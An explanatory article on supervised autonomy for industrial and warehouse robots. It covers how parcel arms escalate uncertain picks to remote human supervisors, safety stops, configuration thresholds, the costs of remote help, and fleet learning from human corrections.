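# Human-supervised autonomy for industrial robots: when robots ask for help and what supervisors must know

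## What supervised autonomy means in a factory or warehouse

In supervised autonomy, a robot does routine work alone and passes other cases to a human supervisor to decide. The supervisor is also responsible for stopping and restarting the robot. Some supervisors stand beside the robot, while others oversee many robots at once from a remote centre. Factories and warehouses use this arrangement where the work is mostly repetitive but the objects vary too much for engineers to foresee every case, as with mixed parcels on a conveyor belt.

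### How different robots choose their movements

The oldest industrial robots repeat a programmed path. General Motors used an early one, the Unimate, to move and weld die castings, according to ANSI's article *ISO 10218-1:2025*. Such a robot has no information about the part in front of it, so it can handle only objects whose position and orientation never vary. The factory must therefore buy feeding conveyors that present every part in the same way, according to *Low Cost Bin Picking Solution for E-Commerce Warehouse Fulfillment Centers* (2021). If a part is missing, the gripper still closes and the program continues.

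A sensor-guided robot chooses each movement based on what its cameras detect. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023) describes Robin arms, which take packages one at a time from a cluttered belt using eight suction cups that switch on and off individually. A neural network outlines each package in an overhead image and scores the outline. The software then generates many possible grasps and ranks them. A sensor-guided robot can encounter ambiguous cases, where its information supports more than one action, or none with enough confidence.

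Other robots run on a policy, a learned program that turns sensor readings into actions. A policy need not produce outlines or ranked grasps, so engineers may have no obvious place to look for when the robot became unsure. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, describes machines that work on defined tasks in structured surroundings but can learn new actions and become more autonomous. Evidence about one kind of robot does not automatically apply to another. A fence that protects people from a welding arm works whatever program the arm runs, but engineers can infer little about a robot with a learned policy from how often a parcel arm asks for help.

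### Supervisory control

The idea of a person overseeing a partly independent machine is much older than parcel robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Under supervisory control, a person gives a machine goals and limits, and the machine uses its own computer and sensors to carry out the task and report back. This was attractive partly because a machine that handles its own fine movements avoids the problem of delay. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that experiments in the 1960s had shown how hard it is to steer a distant arm when the picture arrives late. The machine can also react faster than a distant person when it is about to hit or drop something. Sheridan adds that many machines can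 be supervised from one station, and that the machine need not be far away.

The report is best known for its ten levels of automation. Shneiderman (2020) discusses them in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, using the summary that became standard. At level 1 the person does everything unaided. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 one suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in what it reports afterwards, until at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

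A parcel arm's level on this scale depends on the parcel. It picks an easy parcel and then records the pick, which is roughly level 7. When a parcel is hard, it sends a person a short list and waits, which is level 3. Shneiderman objects that the scale has only one dimension, so more automation always appears to mean less human control, and he argues that designers should seek high levels of both. The parcel arm is some evidence for his view, since a good rule for referring hard parcels to a person adds control without slowing the easy ones.

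The arm also changes the supervisor's job. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. The review *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (2019), which places supervised autonomy between direct remote control and full autonomy, describes people continuously watching its less capable robots. A supervisor responsible for many arms cannot do that, so most picks go unwatched. The robot's software does much of the monitoring and determines when a person looks.

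### One escalation from start to finish

Escalation is when a robot pauses a task and passes the decision to a person. For example, the camera on an arm that moves parcels one at a time from a belt to a sorting machine might detect a clear plastic bag lying over a cardboard box. The box may be inside the bag, in which case the arm should lift both as one parcel, or the bag may be a separate parcel, with something thin folded into one end, that has slid on top. A wrong guess can send two parcels into the sorter together, and the one with the hidden label may end up at the other's destination.

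The sequence begins when the software detects that its confidence is low. *Automated Parcel Induction* is a sales page from Plus One Robotics, an American company that sells vision software together with a remote help service. According to the page, the software gives each item a confidence score. If no score is high enough, the arm either stirs the pile and takes a new picture or sends a request to a person. Researchers have built similar triggers. In *Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions*, Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues had a robot call a remote operator when a confidence measure indicated that recognition had failed. In companion work, Kaipa and colleagues had the robot also call when its estimate of a part's position was too uncertain to plan how to separate the part from the others.

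Clear film barely shows in an image, however, so the software may outline a single box and give it a high confidence score. The robot then doesn't ask for help, and the supervisor never learns that there was anything to check. *Tele-Assistance for Semi-Autonomous Robots* (Rogers and Murphy, 1993) describes this difficulty in an early help system for mobile robots. Broken sensors were mostly easy to detect, but it was harder to recognize when the sensors worked properly and the surroundings had changed, or when the robot was interpreting good data with the wrong model. In one trial, a robot had collected its data while facing a different part of the room, and its first hypothesis was a sensor malfunction. Asking for help when it is needed therefore depends heavily on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

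When the software flags uncertainty, the arm typically holds still, though designs vary. Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* mentions halting, hovering over the target, and leaving the task to restart it later. The motors may stay powered so that the arm can resume as soon as it receives an answer, and a passer-by can easily mistake a waiting arm for one that is switched off. The conveyor belt must also stop, or the scene will change before anyone looks at it.

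The arm then sends its image and its candidate actions: lift the bag and box together, lift the bag alone, stir the pile, or reject both. Suay, Majumdar and Grollman explain in *Robots Work, People Rule* that Plus One's remote supervisors, called crew chiefs, look at the same image as the robot and click on the item to pick. This lets them answer quickly, but glare that hides an item from the software may hide it from the person too. The right action may also be missing from the list, or the person may get used to accepting the first option. Rogers and Murphy's design gave the operator more information. The robot first tried to solve the problem itself, then sent its sensor data with a log of the explanations it had tested, and the operator's software could request more images.

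A robot's request for help may be delayed or go unanswered because other arms' requests are ahead of it, the network has dropped, or the night shift is short of staff. The robot therefore needs a harmless default action it can take without an answer, such as diverting doubtful parcels to a reject bin.

Suay and colleagues, engineers at Plus One, say the whole interruption lasts five to six seconds, compared with minutes for a worker to walk to the robot. The person's answer can be wrong, or the software can misinterpret a correct one. For example, the person might click on a bag to indicate both the bag and the box inside it, but the software might interpret the click as indicating only the bag.

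Before moving, the robot should take a new image and compare it with the one the person judged, because the parcel may have slid since then. If the comparison is too loose, the robot will miss a small shift in clear film, but if it is too strict, a shadow will make the robot reject a good answer and ask again. In Plus One's published sequence, the person's selection goes straight to the robot, but the source is a short sales page that may omit the check.

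Even after a correct answer, the arm's suction cups can lose their hold on film or lift two parcels at once. Plus One's system therefore photographs the place where the parcel lands and checks for doubles, which even good grippers and vision cannot eliminate entirely, according to a 2024 article in the trade magazine Robotics 24/7 based on an interview with the company's chief executive, Erik Nieves. The arm can hold one parcel back while the other moves on. For some customers, the conveyor instead runs backwards to drop both parcels into a reject bin, and an employee sorts them by hand.

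Last, the system logs the image, the options, the answer and the result. Engineers use these logs to improve the software. If the result is missing, the next version can learn to treat a bad pick as a good one. Nieves told Robotics 24/7 that his company deliberately leaves some interventions out of training. If a box bursts, for instance, a robot trained on the intervention might learn to pick up the contents one by one and send loose items to a sorter that can only handle parcels.

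### Requests for help, protective stops and faults

From outside the fence, an arm waiting for an answer looks much like one that has stopped for safety or broken down. A worker at the gate cannot rely on Nieves's remark about stopped robots that "most of the time, it's just confused", though it may well be true of his fleet.

A request for help concerns the task, in this case the bag and the box, while a protective stop is there to protect people. The stop is triggered by a safety function, which is a function of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when a gate opens. Suppose a worker opens the gate while the arm is waiting for an answer, and the crew chief, who may not be able to see the gate, clicks on the bag. The safety function must keep the arm stopped whichever parcel the chief chooses.

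The current international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1:2025, has separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops, according to *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a summary by the standards seller iTeh. The normal stop gives workers an ordinary way to halt the robot without, for example, dropping its load. It should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm. All three stops are different from a robot's pause to ask a person for help, such as with a parcel.

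When there is a fault, someone may have to enter the cell, the enclosed space in which the arm works. A torn suction cup or a parcel wedged under the belt cannot be fixed from a screen. A fault can also look like a parcel that is hard to pick. Plus One gives the example of a suction cup that is wearing out. Picks fail repeatedly, and an experienced person may recognise the cause when the software does not. The company claims that its remote staff can correct more than 98% of the issues it has met, but accepts that some will almost always need local workers.

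Those workers' safety also depends on the robot's operating mode and on whether any protective device has been bypassed. The selected operating mode, such as automatic or manual, determines how the robot moves and which protections apply. A bypass deliberately suspends a protective device, for example with a key or a software setting. If somebody has bypassed the gate switch, opening the gate no longer stops the arm, and a worker who walks in to free a parcel may be standing beside an arm that will move as soon as someone clicks.

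### Remote assistance and teleoperation

In remote assistance, a distant person chooses or approves an action that the robot then carries out itself, whereas in teleoperation the person controls the robot's movements directly. The crew chief who clicks on the bag gives remote assistance, because the arm's controller works out the path and speed. Steering the gripper under the edge of the film with a joystick would be teleoperation.

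The difference between remote assistance and teleoperation matters most when the connection is slow. A two-second delay in remote assistance adds two seconds to the job, provided that the arm checks the scene again, but in teleoperation it leaves the person steering by an outdated image of the gripper's position. Teleoperation also occupies a person for the whole movement, which limits how many robots one supervisor can cover. The patent *Human-Assisted Robotic Picking Apparatus* (Avraham, 2022) accordingly has the robot work alone if it can, ask for a hint if it cannot, and switch to direct remote control only when a hint would not be enough. The hint may be which item to take, how soft it is or where to put it. The patent also allows a mixture in which the arm moves by itself while the person works the gripper.

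### How one setting changes what the supervisor sees

A robot's configuration is everything set or installed that determines what it will do now: hardware, software and policy versions, limits, thresholds, modes and bypasses. Suppose the software gives lifting the bag and the box together a score of 0.85, and the arm must ask for help below 0.90. The arm asks the crew chief. If an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.80 on a busy evening, the arm will no longer ask for help with an identical bag on an identical box.

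Suppose 1,000 scenes in a shift score between 0.80 and 0.90, with an average of 0.85. Under the old setting, the arm sends 1,000 requests for help, which take 100 minutes of human attention at six seconds each. Under the new setting, it sends none for these scenes and, if the scores are well calibrated, makes about 150 wrong picks. A crew chief who doesn't know about the change would notice only that there were fewer requests, and might reasonably conclude that the parcels had become easier to pick.

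This can happen without an engineer changing the setting. Avraham's patent includes a step that adjusts the confidence thresholds according to how many people are available to help. A patent is not proof that any warehouse works this way, but such a system might send the bag to a person at noon and not at midnight.

Supervisors also need to know which version of the vision model a robot is using. Suay and colleagues started one production system with a model trained on about 9,000 images. About 23,000 of its first 36,000 pick cycles triggered a request for human help, because the parcels differed so much from the training images. The model's average precision, a standard score for object detection, was 0.95 on the original test images and 0.58 on the new ones. After retraining on the supervisors' answers, it reached 0.82 on the new images. A supervisor who had learned how the old model behaved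 would have had to learn how the new one did, and would have needed a configuration record (the current, dated account of a robot's configuration and recent changes) to know that the model had changed.

### Three views of the supervisor

People who build, study and regulate these systems disagree about what the supervisor is for. Nieves thinks a person will always be needed to judge hard cases, because new packaging keeps arriving and no model will have been trained on all of it. Others see the supervisor as a temporary teacher whose answers train the robot until it rarely or never has to ask. Safety engineers tend to see the supervisor as a helper on whom safety must never depend, because a person who is tired, busy or misinformed cannot replace a gate switch. This last view is compatible with either of the others, since a crew chief could judge parcels permanently without having any role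 in protecting workers. The disagreement depends largely on whether robots can tell when to ask, whether people can answer quickly and well, and what happens when the people around a robot do not know its current state.

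## The case for people as permanent judges of hard cases

Erik Nieves founded Plus One Robotics on the premise that artificial intelligence would never be good enough to pick parcels entirely alone. In Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*, he calls a warehouse with no people in it unsustainable. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because Plus One charges customers for the help of its remote crew chiefs. But people with no such service to sell, including university engineers, have argued much the same thing.

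### Why unfamiliar parcels keep arriving

Nieves told Robotics 24/7 that a vision system trained on every item in a warehouse and then left without supervisors "is going to work for about two days," until a new package arrives or a familiar item comes in promotional wrapping. Plus One Robotics says engineers cannot list every parcel in advance because the manufacturer chooses a box's colour and shape, the shipping company chooses the label, and packaging changes for the holidays. The company has also found scraps of disintegrated packaging on the belt, and long pieces of paper tangled up with the parcels.

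Statisticians call this a long tail, meaning many kinds of event that are each rare but together fairly common. A robot may run for days without meeting a particular kind, so engineers collect few examples of it for training. Nieves says his customers need at least 25 picks a minute, or 1,500 an hour. If an arm handles 99.9% of them alone, a site with 60 arms still produces 90 hard cases an hour. At 99.99% it produces nine. IEEE Spectrum's *We Need Robots That Are Smart Enough to Ask for Help* similarly says of engineering effort that the last 10, 5 or 1 percent of tasks can be as hard as all the others combined. That is a journalist's rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it is consistent with these figures.

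Engineers can retrain the model, but there is always a delay between when a new package first appears and when a model that can handle it is released. Plus One argues that a person keeps the line running in the meantime. This assumes that the old model usually fails on new packaging. A model that handled unfamiliar packages well would need a person much less often, however fast the packaging changed.

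Owners may also use a better robot for harder work. Brightpick, which makes warehouse robots, acknowledges in *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* that first-attempt errors may rise as its robots take on more complex items. Its robots retry a failed pick with a larger vision-language-action model, a policy that takes in both images and language, and ask a person for help if that also fails. If customers keep adding difficult items, the number of requests for help could stay level for years even as the robots improve.

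Hard cases can go to manual workers instead of remote judges. *The Relative Confusion Matrix, a Tool to Assess Classifiablility* (Balasch, Beinhofer and Zauner, 2020) proposes a check on whether a robot can reliably distinguish the ordered product from others in the same bin. If it can't, the order goes to a manual picking station. *Vulcan Pick*, from Amazon's engineers, describes a similar first check of which items are suitable for a robot that takes them out of fabric storage pods. In such a warehouse, people still do the difficult work by hand, and no robot waits for an answer. The long tail is therefore a good argument for keeping people in the process, but whether some of them should answer robots from a screen depends on what an answer costs.

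### What an answer costs and what a stoppage costs

In a sample of 60 robots at five customers, Plus One Robotics counted 3.8 million remote interventions in 250 million picks, or about 1.5%. At 1,500 picks an hour, each arm would need help about 23 times an hour. The company says each intervention stops the robot for five to ten seconds, so the arm would lose two to four minutes an hour. If a worker had to walk over instead and each visit took two minutes, the same 1,500 picks would take an extra 46 minutes. Two minutes is a modest assumption, because Plus One gives the example of a 500,000-square-foot warehouse. If square, it would be about 215 metres across, which is nearly three minutes' walk.

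These are the company's own figures, and a buyer should not plan on 1.5%. The new installation that Suay and colleagues studied asked for help on almost two-thirds of its pick cycles.

Plus One's financial figures are harder to reconcile. It puts the cost of 300,000 interventions in one warehouse at $15 million with local workers and $750,000 with remote staff, or $50 and $2.50 each. At those rates, 3.8 million remote interventions should have saved about $180 million. The company reports a saving of nearly $5 million in 2023, or about $1.30 per intervention if all 3.8 million took place that year. Perhaps few of the requests would otherwise have led to a visit from a local worker. Without remote help, the arm might have stirred the pile, tried again or rejected the parcel. If the company's count is right, remote help still saved money.

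The cost of a failure also determines how often a robot should ask. Let *p* be the robot's chance of success if it goes ahead alone, *a* the cost of asking and *c* the cost of a failure. Going ahead costs (1 − *p*) × *c* on average, so asking is cheaper whenever *p* is below 1 − *a*/*c*, if the person always answers correctly. With *a* at $2.50 and *c* at $50, the robot should ask whenever its chance of success is below 95%. If the person gets one answer in fifty wrong, the threshold falls to 93%. If a failed pick only drops the parcel back on the belt and costs $5, the threshold is 50%, and the robot should usually go ahead alone. To apply these thresholds, the robot needs well-calibrated estimates of *p*.

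The case for robots asking for help is strongest where failures are expensive. In Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* (2015), Satyandra Gupta, an engineering professor then at the University of Maryland, described a robot that reaches for a part that has shifted, knocks it further away and jams the machinery, which shuts down the whole line. Large car factories avoid such failures by spending heavily on custom equipment and testing, and they spread the expense over a long production run. Small manufacturers that frequently change products can't spread it this way. Gupta argued that robots that call for help before they fail would let these firms automate work they otherwise couldn't.

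Plus One accepts that a local worker may be the better choice if there is only one robot and the worker is usually free. The advantage of a remote centre grows with the number of robots and the distances between them.

### How a request reaches the right person

Once the robot's confidence falls below the threshold, the software has to turn the problem into a question that a person can answer in seconds. At Plus One, crew chiefs answer by clicking on the item to pick. The patent *Methods and systems for remote perception assistance to facilitate robotic object manipulation* (2017) covers an even narrower question. The software draws a line where it calculates the boundary between two objects to be, and asks a remote person to verify it. For two identical boxes pushed together, that may be all the robot needs. But the software must already have identified the source of the trouble, because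 a person who can only approve or correct a line can't report that the suction cup is torn.

Some designs therefore route each request according to the type of problem. ABB's *Exception handling for robot assisted product management*, a patent the Swiss engineering company filed in 2019, describes this for robots that restock shop shelves. If the robot can't identify a product, perhaps because the packaging has changed, the request goes to a clerk on the shop floor, who can look at the item and update the robot's product data. If the robot has identified the product but can't reach it safely, a technician in the back room takes over with a joystick. The technician can also steer the robot to clean up a spill. If the robot has no instructions for the task, for instance because the shop has a new layout, programmers elsewhere write new ones. The robot can store each kind of help for reuse.

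This saves the programmers from having to identify cereal boxes, but it relies on the software to classify the problem correctly. If a crushed packet no longer matches its stored picture, the software may classify it as an unknown product and request data from the clerk, when the right response is to take the packet off the shelf. The clerk therefore needs a way to pass the request on.

Other companies sorted requests by difficulty. Magazino's TORU was a mobile robot that picked and carried shoe boxes in warehouses alongside people. According to the British Footwear Association's *How robots solve challenging situations*, the robot first tried to solve a problem itself. If it couldn't, for example because something blocked a shelf compartment, a nearby worker received a short tutorial on a mobile device, with directions to the robot. Magazino's support centre handled the most difficult cases,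 using the robot's sensor data and a video call or chat with the worker. According to the article, a solution comes "within minutes", whereas Plus One works in seconds, but the longer time is reasonable for a problem that somebody has to clear by hand.

Cognicept, a Singapore company, had remote staff try to solve a robot's problem before it contacted anyone on site. It began helping hotel delivery robots made by the American company Savioke in late 2018. Its chief executive, Michael Sayre, told The Robot Report that the most common failures were robots losing track of their location and robots locking themselves after a bump or an unexpected movement. Junior staff took most calls and passed technical ones to a line manager, who supervised five operators. If the manager couldn't solve the problem remotely either, Cognicept contacted someone on site, such as a hotel's front desk or a warehouse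 foreman. It once had to call hotel staff because a drunk wedding guest had dragged a robot to his room.

Sayre estimated that 300 to 500 robots would keep one operator fully busy, according to Communications of the ACM's *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*. This was a projection, since Cognicept had 14 operators and 60 Savioke robots at the time. It also concerned wheeled robots in corridors, which fail far less often per hour than an arm that makes 1,500 picks. Still, it shows why a robot maker might buy such a service. Staffing one seat day and night takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks, however few calls come in, and several small fleets can share that cost.

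A chain of helpers can also fail to answer. Each helper therefore needs a time limit, after which the request moves to the next person, and the robot needs a fallback if nobody responds. A parcel arm can use its reject bin. A mobile robot in a corridor can wait at the side if it has room to get there, but one that has lost its location may not be able to move at all. Relying permanently on human judgement requires permanent staffing, so a site that cuts its night shift changes what its robots can do at night.

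### The Maryland bin-picking robot

Gupta's group built and tested RoboSAM, a robot that called for help in this way, with funding from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Science Foundation. RoboSAM had to find a particular part in a bin, lift it out and deliver it in a specific position. Parts in a bin lie at all angles and hide one another, which makes them hard for a camera to identify.

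Kaipa and colleagues used a confidence measure that rated how well the software had recognized a part and estimated its position and orientation. When the rating was low, the robot called a remote person before moving. According to University of Maryland's *Less mess, more versatility* (2015), the robot sent pictures of the bin, and the person suggested what to do. If the part was buried, for example, the person might tell the robot to stir the contents and look again.

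In *Addressing Perception Uncertainty Induced Failure Modes in Robotic Bin-Picking*, Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nag and colleagues (2016) did not refer every uncertainty to a person. A part can slip in the gripper, which makes its exact angle uncertain, and the robot may then put it down crooked. For this problem, they gave the robot a set of small corrective movements that needed no sensor, some quicker and others more accurate.

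Gupta called this arrangement "human-on-call". He contrasted it with "human-in-the-loop", his term for having an operator watch the cell constantly and take over when the robot is about to make a mistake. Plus One uses "human-in-the-loop" for a service that Gupta would call human-on-call, so the same phrase can describe opposite demands on a person's attention.

RoboSAM also differed from the help system that Rogers and Murphy built in the early 1990s. Their mobile robot called an operator and sent its diagnostic log only after something had gone wrong. RoboSAM estimated its chance of success before starting, so it could call for help before any parts had scattered. It asked for advice on one step, which takes less expertise to give than a diagnosis. But the operator also had less information, which made it harder to discover that the robot had misidentified its problem.

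In laboratory experiments with a two-armed Baxter robot, the Maryland team showed that a robot could rate its own recognition and use a person's answer, but how often a robot in a factory would ask for help would depend on the factory's parts and the threshold for asking. Sankaran, Pitzer and Osentoski (2012) measured how often people had to help a different system, which combined automatic recovery with human intervention. Over 250 trials of two tasks, their software reduced human intervention from 26% to 4% on one task and from 46% to 9% on the other.

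Both sides can use that result. Automatic recovery removed at least four-fifths of the interventions, so many cases that look as if they need a person do not. Yet at the pace of a parcel arm, even 4% would mean 60 calls an hour. The Maryland group also later automated more. *Handling Perception Uncertainty in Simulation-Based Singulation Planning for Robotic Bin Picking* (Kumbla, Thakar and colleagues, 2018) used fast simulations to test different ways of separating a part from its neighbours, and the predictions matched physical experiments well. Two years earlier, failure to plan that separation had been one reason to call a person.

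### Who is responsible for the answer

Some defenders of permanent supervision would want a person involved even if the robot could manage alone. Nieves wants people in charge partly because there are things a parcel robot should not do, however capable it is. An arm may be able to gather up the contents of a burst box, but somebody has to decide whether to repack them, return them or throw them away, and the owner may later want to know who decided. Because Plus One's system logs each crew chief's answer, a company can trace a bad pick to a human choice.

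The person who clicks may not be the right one to hold responsible. A crew chief has only a few seconds and one image to go on, and did not choose the threshold, the model or the options on the screen. If the software outlines two parcels as one and the crew chief clicks on the outline, whoever released the software is at least partly responsible for the mistake. Outside help centres make responsibility even harder to assign. Sayre warned in The Robot Report that a site with two or three support providers could end up in a "blame game", though he was also promoting his own company as the single point of contact.

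Cognicept's rule for robots that had tipped over is a better model of responsibility. Its operators did not release the lock until they had looked at all the sensor data and alerted someone. They had time, evidence and the authority to refuse. An organisation can reserve such decisions for a named person and let the robot handle ordinary uncertainty about parcels. Accountability therefore justifies a permanent human role, but a much smaller one than answering every request.

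### The objection about hidden and relocated labour

Critics object that a robot with a remote help centre only appears to work alone. The customer sees an arm moving parcels, while people in another city or country make the difficult choices, perhaps for lower pay. The industry's own accounts lend this some support. Communications of the ACM reported that Cognicept's operators were in Singapore, and Sayre later told The Robot Report that a team in Bangalore performed the interventions. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, saw an advantage for firms expanding overseas, which could outsource such work and keep their own headcount down. IEEE Spectrum suggested that anonymous online workers might answer robots' questions for a small fee.

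Plus One can fairly reply that it doesn't hide its crew chiefs, since it advertises them as part of the product. The company notes that many makers of humanoid robots have released videos in which it is hard to tell how much the robot does alone, and suggests looking at technology companies' job advertisements for clues. Suay and colleagues, who work for Plus One, state that no installation of their system has ever led to a dismissal. They offer no data, and a warehouse can also reduce its workforce by not replacing people who leave. Gupta addresses the quality of the work instead, and expects people to move from monitoring robots and cleaning up after them to helping with problems that robots find difficult.

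The economics do not depend on low pay. A six-second answer from a supervisor who earns $60 an hour costs ten cents, or a dollar if the supervisor spends nine-tenths of the shift waiting. Most of Plus One's $2.50 must therefore pay for something other than answering time. A company could employ well-paid supervisors near the warehouse and still save money wherever a stoppage costs $50. But the model does not require this, and a customer who sees only the price per robot has little reason to ask where the crew chiefs work.

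The working conditions may matter as much as the location. A fully occupied supervisor who spent six seconds on each decision would make 600 an hour, which is hard to reconcile with Gupta's hope for more interesting work. Bilge Mutlu, who studies how people work with robots at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Communications of the ACM that operators who constantly switch between different types of robot could burn out. He also raised concerns about the privacy of people on camera, especially in hospitals. Starship Technologies, which runs delivery robots, told the magazine that it would not contract out its operators' work because the job takes skill and training. That is one company's policy, but it shows that a firm can rely on remote human judgement without treating its operators as interchangeable.

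## The case for human help as a stage towards full autonomy

Many researchers who train robots treat a request for help as a sign of a gap in the training data. A person who corrects a robot gets the job moving again and produces an example of what the robot should have done. If every robot in the fleet learns from that example, nobody should have to give the same correction twice. Requests should then fall towards zero, and the need for a supervisor should be temporary.

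A direct reply to Nieves's argument about new packaging is that, even if new wrapping keeps arriving, the amount of human work depends on how fast the robots learn to handle it. Suppose parcels in a new wrapping reach a fleet's arms 50 times an hour, and each one triggers a request until engineers release a model that can handle it. If the fleet runs around the clock and the release takes two weeks, supervisors answer 16,800 requests, but if it takes three hours, they answer 150.

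If people always judge the hard cases, a fleet twice as large needs about twice as many answers. If the robots learn from those answers, a company can apply each one to every robot it owns, so each answer becomes more useful as the fleet grows.

### How a correction becomes training data

The loop starts with a robot working under its current policy. When it makes a mistake, or is about to, a person takes over and hands back control once the task is back on course. The system stores the camera and joint-sensor readings at each moment with the action that followed, and marks which actions came from the person. Training software then adjusts the policy to act more like the person did in similar conditions. The new version goes to the fleet and fails in different situations, and people correct those failures too.

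Engineers have to decide which parts of a recording are worth copying. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), researchers from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI kept only successful runs and trained only on the stretches that a person had controlled. They discarded the start of each takeover, when operators hesitate or move the controls abruptly. They also left out the examples that the policy matched worst, though they accept that a large mismatch does not prove the person was wrong. This filter may therefore remove correct but unusual movements.

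### Why corrections near failures teach more

The obvious way to teach a robot, training a policy to copy recordings of an expert doing the task well, often works poorly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why. An expert seldom makes the kinds of mistakes the policy makes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. Once the policy drifts slightly off course, its cameras show scenes unlike those in its training data, which makes it more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

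Suppose a task has *T* steps and the policy chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations an expert meets. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make about *T*ε of them on average. But the first mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps, and in the worst case it makes every later step wrong too, so the upper limit on the average is *T*²ε. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, that limit is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

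Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy acts, and an expert specifies the right action for each situation the policy reaches. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat. Under the paper's assumptions, the extra cost compared with the expert is then about *uT*ε, where *T* is the length of the task, ε is the error rate in situations the learned policies reach, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of finishing the task if the expert takes over afterwards. When an expert can recover quickly, as when straightening a crooked box, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. When a mistake is irreversible, such as crushing the box, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger loses its advantage.

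Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a character-recognition problem, but the idea has also worked on real robot arms. In *SOP* (2026), AgiBot's researchers compared two ways of improving a policy. Adding 80 hours of human demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Several robots may have been practising at once during those three hours, but even four would have accumulated only 12 robot-hours. *AutoIntervene* (2026) tested seven tasks. After two rounds, targeted corrections again outperformed additional full demonstrations overall, and the best method raised mean success by 49.1 percentage points.

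Demonstrations still matter. When the AgiBot researchers gave policies more of them before the corrections began, the policies also finished at a higher level.

### Who decides when a person steps in

In a human-gated scheme, which Gupta called human-in-the-loop, a person decides when to take over. Both AgiBot projects used one such method, HG-DAgger. The person may notice a mistake that the policy is making with complete confidence. But somebody has to keep watching, and Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fleet-DAgger* that people tire and cannot concentrate on many robots at once.

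A robot-gated scheme is closer to his human-on-call. The software decides when to ask, so one person can cover many robots if the software can tell when a robot needs help. This matters more when the robots learn from human corrections. If a robot makes a mistake with high confidence, it doesn't ask for help, so nobody corrects it and the next training set contains no example of the mistake. A robot-gated fleet can keep improving on cases it already recognizes as difficult without learning from the errors it fails to detect. Engineers can reduce this problem by also collecting training examples from failures discovered later, such as two parcels arriving at the sorter together.

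Either the operator or the system must also decide when to return control to the robot. *AutoIntervene* returns it automatically once the robot is back in a situation that the training data cover. An operator who returns control by pressing a button may carry on for longer, and the extra recording covers movements the policy can already make.

### Dividing a few people among many robots

Earlier research mostly paired one teacher with one robot. Hoque and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how a few remote people should divide their time among many robots that run the same policy and learn from the same corrections. Their software continually gives every robot a priority score and sends the next free person to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if people are idle. Anyone who starts helping a robot stays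 with it for a minimum time, to avoid switching constantly between robots.

The version they favoured gives priority to robots that are stuck, then to uncertain ones, then to those at risk of getting stuck. At the beginning, however, it leaves stuck robots idle so that people can correct the others and improve the policy sooner. That may be sensible in a laboratory, but a warehouse manager with lorries to fill might object, because teaching robots can take up time that the same people need to keep them working.

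Hoque and colleagues measured the result as return on human effort. For *N* robots and *M* people, it is:

(*M* / *N*) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of one. Suppose 100 robots and ten people complete 5,000 tasks using 1,000 units of human time, for a return of about 0.50. If the robots then use half as much help and complete 4,900 tasks, the return rises to about 0.98, although 100 more tasks have failed. In the formula, a failure lowers the return only through the lost reward, unless a person also has to spend time resetting the robot. If each failure costs $50, the 100 extra failures cost $5,000, which a company should count separately.

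In *Fleet-DAgger*'s simulations of 100 robots and ten supervisors, all of them computer programs, the favoured method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. With four real arms pushing blocks and two human supervisors, it was only slightly ahead. One likely reason is that a person may choose any of several equally good pushes, so the policy can appear uncertain when it needs no help. The mathematical model also assumes that all supervisors are equally capable, understand each situation perfectly and switch between robots instantly. *Q-OIL* (2026), which analyses real interventions in robot manipulation, reports that common simulated supervisors do not behave like the people they replace. *Fleet-DAgger* is now mainly useful as an early statement of the staffing problem, and a factory could not use its simulations to decide how many people to hire.

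### What fleets of real robots have learned

The main *SOP* experiment used ten two-armed robots and lasted three hours. Four robots restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. People corrected them, and all ten contributed to one shared policy. Afterwards the policy succeeded in 94% of 200 grocery trials, 96% of 50 laundry trials and 98% of 50 box trials. The researchers also ran laundry folding and box assembly for more than 36 hours without a decline in performance. These results are strong for three hours of teaching, but AgiBot was testing its own robots, and a typical training session included about 70% of the grocery items used in the test.

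*Learning from Fleet Experience* goes further by eventually improving its robots without human corrections. The researchers trained policies for five tasks, including folding T-shirts, screwing parts onto a stool and packing a phone with its accessories. After copying demonstrations, the policies succeeded 36.3% of the time on average. Corrections raised this to 81.0%. The researchers then stopped the corrections and trained the policies on the robots' own successful runs, using each failure to find the parts of those runs that most needed practice. Average success reached 97.3% across 120 trials per task on two robots that had contributed no training data.

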